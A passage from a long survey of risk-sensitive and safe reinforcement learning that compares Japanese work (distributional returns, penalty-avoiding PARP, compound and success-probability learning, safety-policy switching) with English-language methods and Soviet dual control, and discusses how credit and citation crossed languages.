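where δ is the TD error and σ′ belongs to the next state. The update for μ is ordinary TD learning. Multiplying the change in σ by 2σ gives, apart from a very small term, the change in the variance, and the result is the Japanese variance update of 2001. Both 2010 papers cite the 2001 work, but they place it in the wrong journal, the Japanese edition of the *IEICE Transactions on Information and Systems*. They also describe its method as assuming Gaussian returns. The variance equation holds for returns of any shape, and the assumption only becomes necessary when someone wants to get a quantile out of it.

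When a curve is fitted to the distribution of returns, a short formula gives the quantile. For a Gaussian, the 10% quantile is about μ − 1.28σ. The agent then prefers the action with the highest quantile in its current state. Morimura and colleagues call this method heuristic because the best policy for a quantile may not be stationary, and they look for a good stationary policy instead.

Their main test was a grid of 18 squares beside a cliff. The agent moved in its chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three with probability 0.1. Reaching the goal earned 12 and stepping off the cliff cost 10. Ordinary Q-learning took a route that risked a fall, while the agent that maximised the 10% quantile of a Gaussian avoided it. The researchers then made the penalty random, with the same average of 10. In one version it followed a gamma distribution, a common model of financial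 losses, and in the other a Student's t-distribution with infinite variance. Each agent learned for 300,000 steps. These are the average results from the start square:

| Agent | Gamma: mean | Gamma: 10% quantile | Gamma: 1% quantile | Student's t: mean | Student's t: 10% quantile | Student's t: 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 12.75 | 6.20 | −13.58 | 7.57 | −0.47 | −39.60 |
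| Heger's worst case | −0.09 | 0.00 | −3.08 | −0.18 | −0.20 | −7.47 |
| Gaussian, maximising the 10% quantile | 10.00 | 6.58 | 2.50 | 6.74 | 4.02 | −1.96 |
| Laplace, maximising the 10% quantile | 13.06 | 5.00 | −19.56 | 11.94 | 7.32 | −9.27 |
| Skewed Laplace, maximising the 10% quantile | 10.84 | 7.03 | 0.35 | 9.99 | 6.27 | −2.07 |
| Skewed Laplace, maximising the 30% quantile | 12.53 | 7.90 | −6.10 | 8.68 | 3.73 | −16.26 |

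With gamma penalties, the Gaussian agent's average return fell by 2.75 and its 1% quantile rose by 16. The Laplace agent was set to be just as cautious but had worse tails than plain Q-learning. Its update limits how far one surprising observation can move the centre of the learned distribution, which protects it from freak observations but also makes it learn less from a real disaster. With Student's t penalties, that protection helped, and the Laplace agent had the best mean and the best 10% quantile in the table.

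With gamma penalties, the skewed Laplace agent also reached a better 10% quantile when it aimed at the 30% quantile than when it aimed at the 10% quantile. Morimura and colleagues take this as a sign that the model overestimates risk. A user of the parametric method therefore needs to know the rough shape of the loss distribution, which is usually unknown for rare accidents.

### What the 2017 work added

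Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, write the same equation, under the same name, in terms of the random return Z: the distribution of Z(s, a) equals that of R + γZ(s′, a′). They extended the theory by explaining when repeated use of the equation leads to the right answer.

They measured distance with the Wasserstein metric, which reflects how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For example, if one guess about the next state is a guaranteed return of 10 and another is a guaranteed return of 11, the guesses are 1 apart. After one step with γ = 0.8 and the same reward, they are 0.8 apart. For a fixed policy, each update shrinks the distance between any two guesses by at least the factor γ, so there is only one solution and repeated updates approach it. The proof builds on work by Uwe Rösler from 1992.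 Morimura and colleagues had used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which does not have this property. In the example, it is 1, its maximum, both before and after the step.

When the agent also improves its policy, the guarantee fails. In an example from Bellemare and colleagues, one action always returns 0 and the other returns 1.1 or −0.9 with equal chance, averaging 0.1. If the agent's estimate places the second action's results 0.2 too low, the certain 0 looks better and the agent switches to it. Its predicted distribution then changes from two outcomes to one, and its distance from the correct distribution grows from 0.2 to 1. The distributions are not guaranteed to converge, although their means still do.

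Their algorithm, C51, fixes 51 possible returns at equal intervals from −10 to 10 and learns a probability for each. An update moves each value z to r + γz and splits its probability between the two nearest fixed values. With r = 1 and γ = 0.95, the value 2 moves to 2.9, so 75% of its probability goes to 2.8 and 25% to 3.2. The program then reduces the KL divergence between the resulting target distribution and its current prediction, holding the target fixed.

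That last step is close to the parametric method of 2010, which reduces the same divergence in the same direction and also treats the target as fixed. C51 replaces a curve of two or three parameters with 51 adjustable probabilities, so it can represent several separate peaks. It needs the sharing step because the shifted values rarely line up with the fixed ones, a problem smooth curves do not have. The particle method instead keeps the weights equal and moves the values. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues returned to movable values of equal weight in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017). Their method fits the values in a different way and outperformed C51.

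The largest practical change was scale. The 2010 methods used tables for tasks with fewer than 20 states. C51 used a deep neural network, a function with many layers of adjustable weights, and learned to play 57 Atari video games. Its mean score was 701% of a human baseline and its median was 178%. DQN, the earlier deep network it was built on, had a mean of 228% and a median of 79%. The conference version of the paper had reported a higher mean for C51, 1,010%, because the program had played one game, Atlantis, for longer than the standard 30 minutes.

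None of these scores measures caution. C51 chooses the action with the highest mean, and Bellemare and colleagues left choices based on the full distribution to future work. They argue that predicting a distribution helps a network learn the mean, partly because it represents losing and surviving as separate outcomes instead of averaging them into a result that never happens. C51's fixed range would also be a problem for safety, because it records every return below −10 as −10, however severe the loss.

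### How later researchers credited the 2010 papers

Bellemare and colleagues cite the 2010 work in three places. They list both papers among those that used return distributions to design risk-sensitive algorithms, and the parametric paper among those that had used distributional equations. They then cite it as "the Gaussian case" when they say that, to their knowledge, they are the first to use a rich class of parametric distributions. That claim is fair as worded, since a distribution with 51 free probabilities is much richer than a skewed Laplace curve. But they do not mention there that the parametric paper had gone beyond the Gaussian, or that the particle method could already approximate any shape.

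Later papers differ in how much credit they give the 2010 papers. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists both first among methods that learn return distributions, and *Distributional Bellman Operators over Mean Embeddings* credits the distributional Bellman operator to both the parametric paper and Bellemare and colleagues. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (2024) introduces the field by citing Morimura's work beside the 2017 paper and the textbook *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* by Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland (2023). But *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the approach as "recently introduced" in 2017 and C51 as the first distributional algorithm, although the particle method is seven years older.

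The distributional Bellman equation counts as absorbed because the 2017 paper uses it under its 2010 name and cites the source. It was not wholly new in 2010. Bellemare and colleagues trace the study of return distributions to operations research of the 1970s and 1980s, including Sobel's. The link to C51 itself is weaker. C51 closely resembles the parametric method, and Bellemare and colleagues knew that paper, but they do not say they started from it.

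### What the comparison shows about language

The 2010 papers and the 2001 variance algorithm both came from researchers in Japan. The algorithm was published in Japanese and went largely unused abroad, while the 2010 papers were published in English and entered the standard account. Language is only one of the differences. The 2010 papers came out nine years later, at large international conferences, and offered a framework for any risk criterion, whereas the 2001 paper offered one update. They also benefited by chance when a well-known laboratory took up return distributions for a different purpose and got record scores.

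Publishing in English was not enough by itself to get a paper noticed, as the 2019 description of C51 shows. The 2001 paper was noticed despite being in Japanese, and Morimura and colleagues cited it twice in English, although they gave the wrong journal. The two cases differ in so many ways that they are compatible with a large effect of language or with none. Separating that effect would require many pairs of papers similar in content, date and venue, or papers that appeared in Japanese and were translated later, so that citations before and after translation could be compared.

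### Recent work from Japan

*Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence* (2024), by Kaito Ito and Kenji Kashima (not the Hisashi Kashima of the 2010 papers), builds on "control as inference", which treats choosing actions as a problem of estimating probabilities. It replaces the usual KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable parameter that sets the agent's attitude to risk. As the parameter approaches zero, the method becomes the ordinary risk-neutral one.

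Xun Shen and colleagues, in *Flipping-Based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024), study tasks in which the probability of an unsafe event must stay below a limit. They prove that some optimal policy uses at most a weighted coin toss between two actions in each state. A robot allowed only a little risk can then take exactly that amount by mixing a bold action with a cautious one.

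In their mean-variance work, Kato and colleagues train an agent to maximise the expected value of a quadratic utility, aG − bG², where G is the return, so they don't need to estimate the variance. If m is the mean return, this expected value equals am − bm² − bVar(G), so if two policies have the same mean, the one with less variance scores higher. An unbiased estimate of the variance's gradient would need two independent samples, because the variance includes the squared mean, but the agent can compute G and G² from the same run.

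## Avoiding penalties, counting successes and compounding gains: Japanese alternatives to expected reward

Variance penalties and return distributions both depend on a number that a designer sets for each outcome. If a fall loses 10 points, the agent uses that number to weigh falls against deliveries, and a poorly chosen number leads to poor decisions about risk. From the 1990s, Kazuteru Miyazaki and Shigenobu Kobayashi, who also co-authored the 2001 variance algorithm, developed methods that need only an order of importance between rewards and penalties. Other researchers in Japan changed the objective by compounding gains instead of adding them, or by counting successes. Some separated what a robot has learned to avoid from what it has learned to do.

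### Credit for a whole episode

TD learning corrects a forecast after every step. Profit Sharing, whose name comes from 1980s American work on rule-learning systems, updates only when the agent reaches a reward, strengthening every rule (a state paired with one of its actions) that led there. The last rule before a reward r gains weight r, the one before it gains γr, the one before that γ²r, and so on. The agent picks actions by roulette, with probabilities proportional to their accumulated weights.

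This scheme can give a useless action too much credit. If the robot turns on the spot five times before it leaves the storeroom, the turning rule appears five times in a successful episode. A theorem that Miyazaki and colleagues published in 1994 shows how fast the credit must shrink to prevent this. 鈴木, 松井 and 世木 use it in the form γ = 1/(L + 1), where L is the number of useful actions competing with the useless one. If the exit earns one unit of credit per episode, the turning rule earns less than γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/L, however often the robot turns. Over n episodes the L useful actions share n units, so at least one of them has n/L or more, which is more than the turning rule has.

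In long tasks, this protection leaves early rules with very little of the reward. With three useful actions, γ is ¼, and a rule six steps before the last one receives 1/4,096 of the reward. But the method learns quickly from its first successes, and because it never uses the forecast for the next state, it can handle some tasks in which the agent cannot observe the full state. It looks for a policy that keeps earning some reward, which may not be the best policy.

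This scheme cannot handle penalties, because a negative weight would give an action a negative probability. 鈴木 and colleagues fixed this by adding the same amount to the weight of every action in a state whenever one fell too low. Their agent learned to balance a pole in all 20 runs, although its only feedback was a penalty of 1 when the pole fell. In their version, a large enough reward can still offset a penalty.

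### Marking the way back from a penalty

Miyazaki, Tsuboi and Kobayashi (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning for Penalty Avoiding Rational Policy Making*, treated penalties as something to exclude. Their penalty-avoiding rational policy making algorithm (PARP) first removes every rule that can lead to a penalty and then learns from rewards, by Profit Sharing or a similar method, among the rules that remain. Miyazaki, Namatame and Kobayashi, in *Proposal and Evaluation of the Improved Penalty Avoiding Rational Policy Making Algorithm*, a book chapter of 2009, give the definitions in English:

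- A rule is irrational if, in every episode, it lies only on detours, which are stretches that bring the agent back to a state it had already visited. Any other rule is rational.
- A rule is a penalty rule if and only if it incurs a penalty or can lead to a penalty state.
- A penalty state is one in which every rule is either a penalty rule or irrational.

The second and third definitions refer to each other, so the algorithm works backwards. It first marks the rules that directly incurred a penalty. It then marks each state that has no acceptable rule left, marks each rule that can lead to a marked state, and repeats these two steps until it finds no new states to mark.

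Suppose the robot has recorded the following moves in a building with five locations:

| State | Recorded actions | After marking |
|---|---|---|
| A, storeroom | go to B; go to C | both allowed |
| B, ramp | go to the workbench (reward) | allowed |
| C, corridor | go to B; go to D | only B allowed |
| D, landing | go to E | penalty state |
| E, top of the stairs | step down (penalty); turn on the spot | penalty state |

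The algorithm first marks stepping down at E as a penalty rule. The only other action at E is turning, which is irrational because it always returns to E, so E becomes a penalty state. The move from D to E is then a penalty rule, and since D offers no other action, D becomes a penalty state too. The move from C to D is therefore also marked. The corridor does not become a penalty state, because the robot can still go from C to the ramp. After only one fall, the robot avoids a move two steps before the stairs. Ordinary TD learning, without eligibility traces, would need repeated visits to propagate the penalty that far back.

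If a deterministic policy with a positive average reward remains after the marking, an agent that follows it will avoid every penalty that the recorded moves can produce. This guarantee covers only the recorded moves. The robot must receive a penalty before it can mark the first rule, and an untried action on the ramp may lead to another drop.

The marking does not depend on how likely a fall is. Even if the step down at E reached the workbench on 99 trips in 100, the first fall would close off E, D and the move from C to D. Heger's worst-case learning reacts to a single fall in the same way. The 2009 chapter is not quite consistent on this point. Its definition, which is more cautious than its printed procedure, makes E a penalty state. The procedure leaves unmarked any state with a rational rule that can reach an unmarked state, so it would not mark E, where the step down can reach the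 workbench.

### Less memory, weaker guarantees

PARP has to store every observed move and where it led. With N states and M actions, this takes memory in proportion to MN², so 1,000 states and four actions need up to four million entries. PARP also needs a fallback for states with no safe action, where the agent estimates how likely each action is to lead to a penalty state and takes the one with the lowest probability.

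Miyazaki and colleagues reduced the memory to the order of MN, or 4,000 entries in the same example, by marking backwards only within each episode. For each rule, they count how often the agent has used it and how often it has been marked as a penalty rule. The second count divided by the first is the rule's penalty level. They forbid a rule only if this level exceeds a cut-off between 0 and 1, so a cut-off of 0 forbids any rule that has ever led to a penalty, while a cut-off of 1 forbids none.

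They tested this on a simulated soccer task in which two robots pass a ball while an opponent tries to intercept it. The robots received the same penalty for losing the ball, for a pass of 40 cm or less, and for taking longer than 12 seconds. Over 100 runs with each setting, a cut-off of 0.8 gave the best success rate. An earlier low-memory version failed to learn the task. With the 0.8 cut-off, real robots learned to pass faster than with Q-learning in four runs.

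A cut-off of 0.8 permits rules that were marked as bad up to four times out of five, so little of the original guarantee remains. The robots learned to avoid running out of time, but they did not learn to lose the ball less often. Running out of time was the most common failure, and because all failures carried the same penalty, the policy specialised in avoiding it. Miyazaki and colleagues conclude that different failures should have different penalties. A single penalty would be a worse problem for safety, because the most serious accidents are usually the rarest.

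Marking individual states becomes impossible when positions and speeds vary continuously, since the robot almost never returns to exactly the same state. Miyazaki and Kobayashi (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning for Penalty Avoidance in Continuous State Spaces*, adapted PARP to continuous inputs and confirmed that it could balance a pole on a moving cart. Watanabe, Miyazaki and Kobayashi (2009), in *A New Improved Penalty Avoiding Rational Policy Making Algorithm for Keepaway*, applied an improved version to a soccer exercise in which one team tries to keep the ball. Miyazaki (2012), in *Proposal of the Continuous-Valued Penalty Avoiding Rational Policy Making Algorithm*, extended PARP to continuous outputs and reported that it worked on pole balancing and on a two-legged LEGO robot. These tasks show that the approach can work without a table of states, but they provide little evidence about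 how much harm the first penalties would do, because a fallen pole or a lost ball does almost none.

Sugiura and Yamauchi, in *Optimality of the Acquisition in Continuous Value Input Issues, Including Noise*, point to further limits of the continuous version. It reaches the goal quickly and records where it met penalties, but it stops looking for a better policy once it has one. It also has no policy away from the route it has learned, so a robot pushed off that route would have no instructions to follow.

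### Shields and dead ends

Two later lines of English-language research also work backwards from failure. Shielding, which Alshiekh and colleagues published in 2018, places a component between the agent and the world to replace any action that could lead to breaking a safety rule. It is the same kind of method as the safety filters built on barrier functions, but it works on a finite set of states. The shield's designers compute the safe states in advance by treating the environment as an opponent. They remove each state in which every action lets the opponent force a violation, then the states that this makes unsafe, and so on. Dead-end detection, which Fatemi and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for states from which the agent cannot avoid a bad ending, and limits how often the agent may choose actions that lead there.

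As in PARP, the backward step marks a state as lost when all its actions are lost. The three methods differ in what makes an action lost, as three versions of state E show.

| Actions available at E | PARP's definition | Shield | Dead-end detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step down, with a certain fall | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| The same, or turn on the spot forever | unsafe | safe | safe |
| Step down only, with a fall on 1 trip in 100 | unsafe after the first fall | unsafe | safe |

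In the second row, PARP differs from both alternatives. A shield lets the robot enter E because turning there forever violates no safety rule, while PARP keeps it out because it would never get a reward there. In the third row, a shield and PARP both respond to any chance of a fall, while dead-end detection takes account of how likely the fall is. If an action leads to a dead end with probability p, the agent may choose it with probability at most 1 − p.

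The methods also rely on different information. A shield needs at least a rough model of the environment and a formal statement of what must never happen. With both, it can protect the agent from the first step onward. PARP needs neither, but the agent has to have an accident to learn from it. The shield is clearly better in a factory with a good floor plan. PARP has an advantage where nobody can write down a model and a first accident does little harm.

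It is not established whether the papers on shielding and dead ends cite PARP. If they do not, at most the backward computation was reinvented, and that was already standard in the theory of games on graphs. Miyazaki and colleagues had also tested PARP on noughts and crosses, and Miyazaki, Tsuboi and Kobayashi (2002) applied it to Othello in *Improvements of the Penalty Avoiding Rational Policy Making Algorithm*. In both games, a move "can lead to" a loss if some reply by the opponent would punish it, which is the assumption behind a shield.

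If the method has been neglected, language is a poor explanation. Miyazaki and Kobayashi presented it in English at an IEEE conference in 2000, a year before the Japanese journal paper. KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, lists three more English conference papers from 2001 and 2002. Their vocabulary may have mattered more, because they wrote about penalties, rationality and later "exploitation-oriented learning", and a search for "safe reinforcement learning" could easily miss their papers.

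### Gains that compound

A loss of 50% and a gain of 50% average to zero, but an investor who has one after the other ends up with 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of the original money. An agent that adds up its rewards would value this pair of outcomes at zero. *Learning Risk-Averse Behavior Using Compound Reinforcement Learning* (Matsui and Ochiai, 2013) uses a learning rule that compounds returns, as the investor's money does. Tohgoroh Matsui, who had also worked on penalties in Profit Sharing, first used the rule for finance. The 2013 paper applies it to robots, and opens with the machines that fell on stairs or broke their communication cables inside the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant.

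The agent observes a rate of return R at each step and stakes a fraction f of its capital. Its objective is based on the discounted compound return

(1 + R₁f)(1 + R₂f)^γ(1 + R₃f)^(γ²)…

Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so Q-learning can estimate its average with one change to the update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[log(1 + Rf) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

With f = 1, a gain of 50% adds 0.405 and a loss of 50% subtracts 0.693. A loss of 100% would subtract an infinite amount, which corresponds to an investor having nothing left to stake.

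Maximising the average logarithm of wealth is the Kelly criterion, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956 as a rule for betting. For the bet above at even odds, the best stake is zero, because any positive f shrinks the capital in the long run. If the chance of winning rises to 60%, the best stake is 40% of capital. Matsui and Ochiai do not mention Kelly. Their version discounts later returns and fixes f in advance rather than optimising it, although Matsui and three colleagues had published a Japanese paper on optimising f that same year.

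The experiment used a grid with a short route past a hole and a longer detour. Falling in counted as a return of −1, the loss of everything. Matsui and Ochiai set f to 0.9 and trained each agent 100 times at each probability of falling. Ordinary Q-learning sometimes chose the short route at every probability below 50%. The compound agent tended to take the short route at 10%, almost always took the detour at 20%, and always took it from 30% upward. When they fixed the probability at 50% and lengthened the detour from 12 steps to 30, Q-learning chose the short route increasingly often, while the compound agent kept taking the detour.

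The size of this effect depends on f. With f = 0.9 a fall contributes log 0.1, or about −2.3, and with f = 0.99 it would contribute about −4.6. The update is ordinary Q-learning with the reward log(1 + Rf), so a designer who entered the transformed rewards directly would get exactly the same agent. Compounding gives a reason for choosing those rewards, and the reason is strong for money, where losses multiply. A robot has no capital to divide, so f is just another parameter for its designer to set.

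Another weakness, which Matsui and Ochiai acknowledge, is that the agent may stop when every route carries some danger, even though it should take the least dangerous one.

Compound reinforcement learning has been available in English almost from the start. The first journal papers, in Japanese, date from 2011. Matsui, Goto, Izumi and Chen presented *Compound Reinforcement Learning: Theory and An Application to Finance* at the European Workshop on Reinforcement Learning that same year, and the proceedings appeared in 2012. Only the application to avoiding danger depends on a Japanese text, a two-page conference paper with an English abstract. Since the objective goes back to Kelly, compound reinforcement learning is better described as a new use of an English-language idea than as an idea that English-language research missed.

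### Counting successes

Matsui also co-wrote a 2015 paper in Japanese with Takeyama, Kano and Nakamura that keeps the product but replaces money with probability. Horie, Matsui and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Based on Action Values Combined with Success Probability and Profit*, describe how it works. The agent estimates the chance P that each action succeeds and values a course of action by

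P₁ × P₂^γ × P₃^(γ²) × …

Taking the logarithm again gives a sum that TD learning can handle. The agent first removes every action whose summed logarithm is −0.1 or less, a threshold that corresponds to a success probability of about 90%. It then chooses among the remaining actions by their ordinary reward. The designer has to specify what counts as a failure and how much failure is tolerable, but no longer has to choose a penalty for it.

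The estimate of P is (successes + 1)/(attempts + 1). The extra 1 keeps the logarithm finite, but it also gives untried actions a success probability of 100%, which encourages experiments that a real robot should avoid. Discounting also makes later accidents look less likely. With γ = 0.9, a 50% chance of surviving a danger ten steps after the next step enters the product as 0.5^0.35, or 78%. The product is therefore a score rather than the probability that the robot comes through safely.

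Horie and colleagues concentrate on a third weakness. If every action is too dangerous, the agent removes them all and has nothing left to choose from. In a corridor whose only exit carried a 50% chance of failure, the 2015 method shuttled between two squares without ever approaching the exit. Their remedy combines the success score p with the ordinary value Q:

EQ = pQ if Q ≥ 0, and EQ = (1 − p)Q if Q < 0.

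The new method keeps every action available but lowers the value of risky ones, so an action worth 100 with a score of 0.5 counts as 50. In the corridor, the new agent learned to head for the exit in 14 of 20 runs, and in the other six it turned back at one square. In a second grid, three exits had the same average reward but only one was free of risk. Both the old and the new method found the safe exit, while ordinary Q-learning treated all three alike.

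In the formula for negative values, 1 − p is zero when success is certain, so safe actions with values of −1 and −100 both count as 0 and the agent cannot tell them apart. Horie and colleagues tested only rewards of zero or more, where this cannot happen.

Whether an agent that stops has failed depends on what the designer wants. In the corridor, standing still was wrong because failure carried no penalty and success earned a reward of 100. It would also be wrong for a rescue robot with people waiting, even if going ahead might destroy the robot. But doing nothing may be right for a machine beside a worker. None of these methods can determine this from success counts alone, and combining p with Q brings back the penalty for failure that the 2015 method had removed.

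### Keeping what a robot has learned to avoid

All of these agents learn about danger and their task at the same time, so they usually have to learn about falls again for each new task. *Reinforcement Learning with Reusing Mechanism of Avoidance Actions* (Yamaguchi, Sugimoto and Kawato, 2009) splits the value function into Q₀, which is learned from task rewards such as the speed of a tennis serve, and Q₁, which is learned from penalties such as the damage from a fall. The robot chooses actions by Q₀ + Q₁. When it starts a new task, it resets Q₀ to zero and keeps Q₁, so dangerous actions already have lower values on its first attempt.

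This only works if Q₁ does not depend on the old task. Russell and Zimdars had already split values in a 2003 English paper on "Q-decomposition", in which each part evaluates the action that the robot will actually take next. Their sum is correct, but Q₁ then measures the penalties on the route that suited the old task. In ordinary Q-learning, each part is calculated as if the robot will take the action that part values most, so Q₁ is independent of the task but the sum can be wrong. Suppose that at a fork one action brings a reward of 10 together with a penalty of 10, and the other brings nothing. The task part values the fork at 10, based on the first action, and the avoidance part values it at 0, based on the second. The sum is 10, but the most the robot can get is 0.

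Yamaguchi and colleagues keep Q-learning but add w times the penalty to the task part's reward, with w large enough for the penalty to dominate. They also keep Q₀ from falling below zero and Q₁ from rising above it. With w = 2, the risky action at the fork has a task reward of 10 − 20 = −10. The limit raises this to 0, which gives the fork its correct value of 0. The correction is only approximate in general, because they deliberately favour avoidance over an exact sum.

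In a windy grid with dangerous squares, reusing Q₁ greatly reduced both the accidents and the time needed to learn a new route, whichever method had trained it. Yamaguchi and colleagues then added traps that gave both a reward of 10 and a penalty of 10. Reuse still helped when the new method had trained Q₁, but with Q₁ from Russell and Zimdars's method, some runs ended in the traps or stayed near the start.

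The result was much weaker on a simulated robot with four links and three joints, whose state has 12 dimensions. The robot learned a slow tennis serve and then reused Q₁ to learn a fast one. It learned the fast serve only slightly faster than a robot that started from scratch, while reuse with the older method made learning slower. Yamaguchi and colleagues also had to add a separate controller to keep the robot's base level. They suggest that the robot had not learned enough about falls in such a large state space, and that their approximation did not separate the two kinds of value cleanly.

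Part of that second problem also arose in PARP in continuous spaces. A single adjustable weight may cover two positions, one where an action is safe and one where it is dangerous, so an accident in one makes the robot avoid the action in both. Yamaguchi and colleagues detect such places by checking whether the best value of Q₀ plus the best value of Q₁ equals the best value of their sum. If it doesn't, they divide the region. On a two-dimensional test course, this raised the number of runs that found the goal from 2 to 12 out of 20.

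### Switching to a safety policy

When values are added together, a large enough task reward can still outweigh a penalty. A robot can avoid this by handing control to a separate policy when danger approaches. *強化学習による差動二輪車制御における未知実証環境での安全推論* (門垣, 高井 and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a two-wheeled robot that has to cross unfamiliar ground without further training. The group comes from the University of Hyogo and the construction company Takenaka.

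The robot has a task policy, trained to reach its destination quickly, and a safety policy, trained to return to the planned path from bad starting positions. In tests, the task policy usually corrected errors of up to 0.15 m but let them grow beyond 0.16 m. A neural network therefore uses data from the last 0.6 seconds to estimate the risk that the robot will stray more than 0.16 m within the next 1.2 seconds. If the estimate exceeds 0.7, the safety policy takes over until the estimate drops again. At this threshold, the network detected 88.3% of coming deviations and raised a false alarm in 7.8% of safe moments. Because deviations were rare, about five alarms in six were false.

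The evaluation used a simulation of a cave near Mount Fuji, with 500 runs under each of six conditions. In the hardest condition, the left wheel delivered 30% of its normal output and the right wheel delivered 100%. During training, no wheel had dropped below 70%.

| Controller | Runs that reached the goal | Average total path error | Average steps in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 79.0% | 11.24 | 2,020 |
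| Conventional PID controller | 91.8% | 18.30 | 1,559 |
| Switching between policies | 93.2% | 11.58 | 2,050 |

Switching turned 71 failures in 500 runs into successes, far more than chance would explain. A PID controller, the standard feedback method in industry, came within seven runs of the same result and reached the goal sooner when it succeeded. But its path error was larger, since it sometimes tipped over when a wheel failed.

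The figures also do not support the abstract's claim that smaller path errors explain the higher success rate. Total error was slightly larger with switching than with the task policy alone, even though the runs were shorter on average, and the largest deviation was nearly the same (0.116 against 0.117). Success meant stopping at the goal within 5,000 steps, so the rise from 79.0% to 93.2% with a failing wheel is good evidence that the robot finished more often but weak evidence that it travelled more safely. Under the other five conditions, the task policy already succeeded in at least 96% of runs, and switching changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

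Recovery RL, which Thananjeyan and colleagues published in English in 2021, has the same basic structure. As 門垣 and colleagues describe it, one policy performs the task, another returns the robot to safety, and the robot switches between them based on a learned estimate of future violations. Recovery RL is meant to protect the robot while it explores and learns, whereas the Hyogo group trains both policies beforehand and only switches between them on site, which suits a robot with little computing power. The group cites Recovery RL and shielding, so here Japanese research adopted ideas from work in English.

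Both the 2009 method and Recovery RL separate avoidance from the task, but Yamaguchi and colleagues add two sets of values and carry one of them over to new tasks, whereas Recovery RL transfers control. The 2026 paper cites neither the 2009 work nor PARP. Only one of its 24 references is in Japanese, an earlier paper by two members of the group, so the group could have read the older Japanese research without translation.

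## Soviet and Russian work on cautious control and quantile criteria

An agent that explores at random may take a dangerous action without learning anything useful. In control theory, the study of how to steer machines and other systems by feedback, a controller can instead select actions based on both their immediate effect and the information they will bring. Alexander Feldbaum, who ran a laboratory at the Institute of Automation and Remote Control in Moscow, introduced this idea in Russian in *Dual control theory. I* (1960). The journal *Avtomatika i Telemekhanika* published the theory in four parts between September 1960 and February 1961. *Dual control theory. II* (1960) derived a general algorithm, and *Dual control theory. IV* (1961) extended it to systems with memory, where past inputs continue to have an effect.

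Dual control concerns uncertainty that a controller can reduce. From the 1970s, other Soviet researchers studied the risk that remains, asking what loss a system can be kept below with a given probability. Their quantile criteria reached English-language research by a different route from dual control.

### The cautious input

Suppose a controller has to bring an output y to a target of 1. The output is y = bu + e, where u is the input, e is random noise with a mean of zero, and b is the gain (the effect of one unit of input). The gain is unknown, and the controller's estimate of it is 0.5, with a variance of 0.25.

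A controller that treats its estimate as the truth applies an input of 2, because 0.5 × 2 = 1. Engineers call this certainty equivalence. Leaving out the noise, which no input can remove, the expected squared error is

E[(bu − 1)²] = (0.5u − 1)² + 0.25u².

The first term is the error in the average output. The second comes from the uncertainty about b and grows with the square of the input. At u = 2 the total is 0 + 1 = 1, which is no better than no input. The total is lowest at u = 1, where it is 0.5. Using a smaller input because b is uncertain is called caution.

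Ritschel's lecture *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (Technical University of Denmark, 2025) gives a general formula for the cautious input. For this system it reduces to u = b̂w/(b̂² + p), where w is the target, b̂ the estimate and p its variance. If the estimate fell to 0.1 with the same variance, certainty equivalence would give an input of 10, while the cautious formula would give 0.38.

But small inputs reveal little about b. If b also drifts over time, the uncertainty grows, the controller applies even smaller inputs, and it may effectively stop controlling the system. Ritschel therefore recommends cautious control only for systems whose parameters are constant or nearly constant.

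Cautious control also does not guarantee safety, because the input of 1 minimises an average and does not limit the worst result. If b follows a bell curve, there is a 16% chance that it is negative, and the cautious input then pushes the output the wrong way.

### What a second step adds

With more than one step, the controller may gain by probing, which means applying a larger input now to learn b and do better later. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, credit Feldbaum with the underlying concept of "dual effect". An input has a dual effect if it affects both the state of the system and the quality of later estimates.

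Suppose the controller in the example has two attempts, the noise has variance 0.25, and b follows a bell curve. After a first input u, the variance of b falls to 0.25/(1 + u²), so an input of 1 halves it. If the controller ignored what it had learned, two cautious attempts would each have an expected loss of 0.5, for a total of 1.00. Updating its estimate after the first attempt reduces the expected total to about 0.92. The best first input, about 1.15, reduces it only to about 0.91, so most of the benefit here comes from learning that would have happened anyway.

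Deliberate probing can matter much more. Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated seven versions of a similar two-step problem, in which a constant push drives the state away from a target of zero. They averaged the cost over 10,000 runs and compared the best first input with those of several approximate methods, including their own, which puts an explicit value on future information. Three of the seven cases show the range:

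| Case | Certainty equivalence: first input, cost | Bar-Shalom and Tse's method: first input, cost | Best: first input, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| II: estimated gain −0.5 | 5.30, 17.18 | 2.00, 12.65 | 2.46, 12.50 |
| IV: estimated gain 0 | 0, 24.10 | 2.40, 18.70 | 1.67, 17.60 |
| VII: no charge for the first error | 0.34, 0.656 | 0.08, 0.681 | 0.85, 0.605 |

In case II, the best input is less than half the certainty-equivalent input, so caution outweighs probing. In case IV, the estimated gain is zero. A controller that treats this estimate as exact applies no input, since an input would have no effect if the gain were zero. It therefore gets no information about the gain and applies no input at the second step either. Three other methods made the same mistake. Probing reduced the loss by 27%.

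Bar-Shalom and Tse write that caution dominates in every case except IV. Case VII in their table also looks like an exception, because the best first input there is more than twice the certainty-equivalent one. Their method produced too small an input in that case and did slightly worse than certainty equivalence. They concluded that none of the approximate methods was superior overall.

### Why the exact solution is usually out of reach

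Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step with a Bellman equation, solves the problem in principle, but it is difficult in practice because the state must include all the information available to the controller. For a single unknown gain, that means an estimate and a variance. Six unknown parameters need six estimates and 21 variances and covariances, so a table with ten values for each of those 27 numbers would have 10²⁷ entries.

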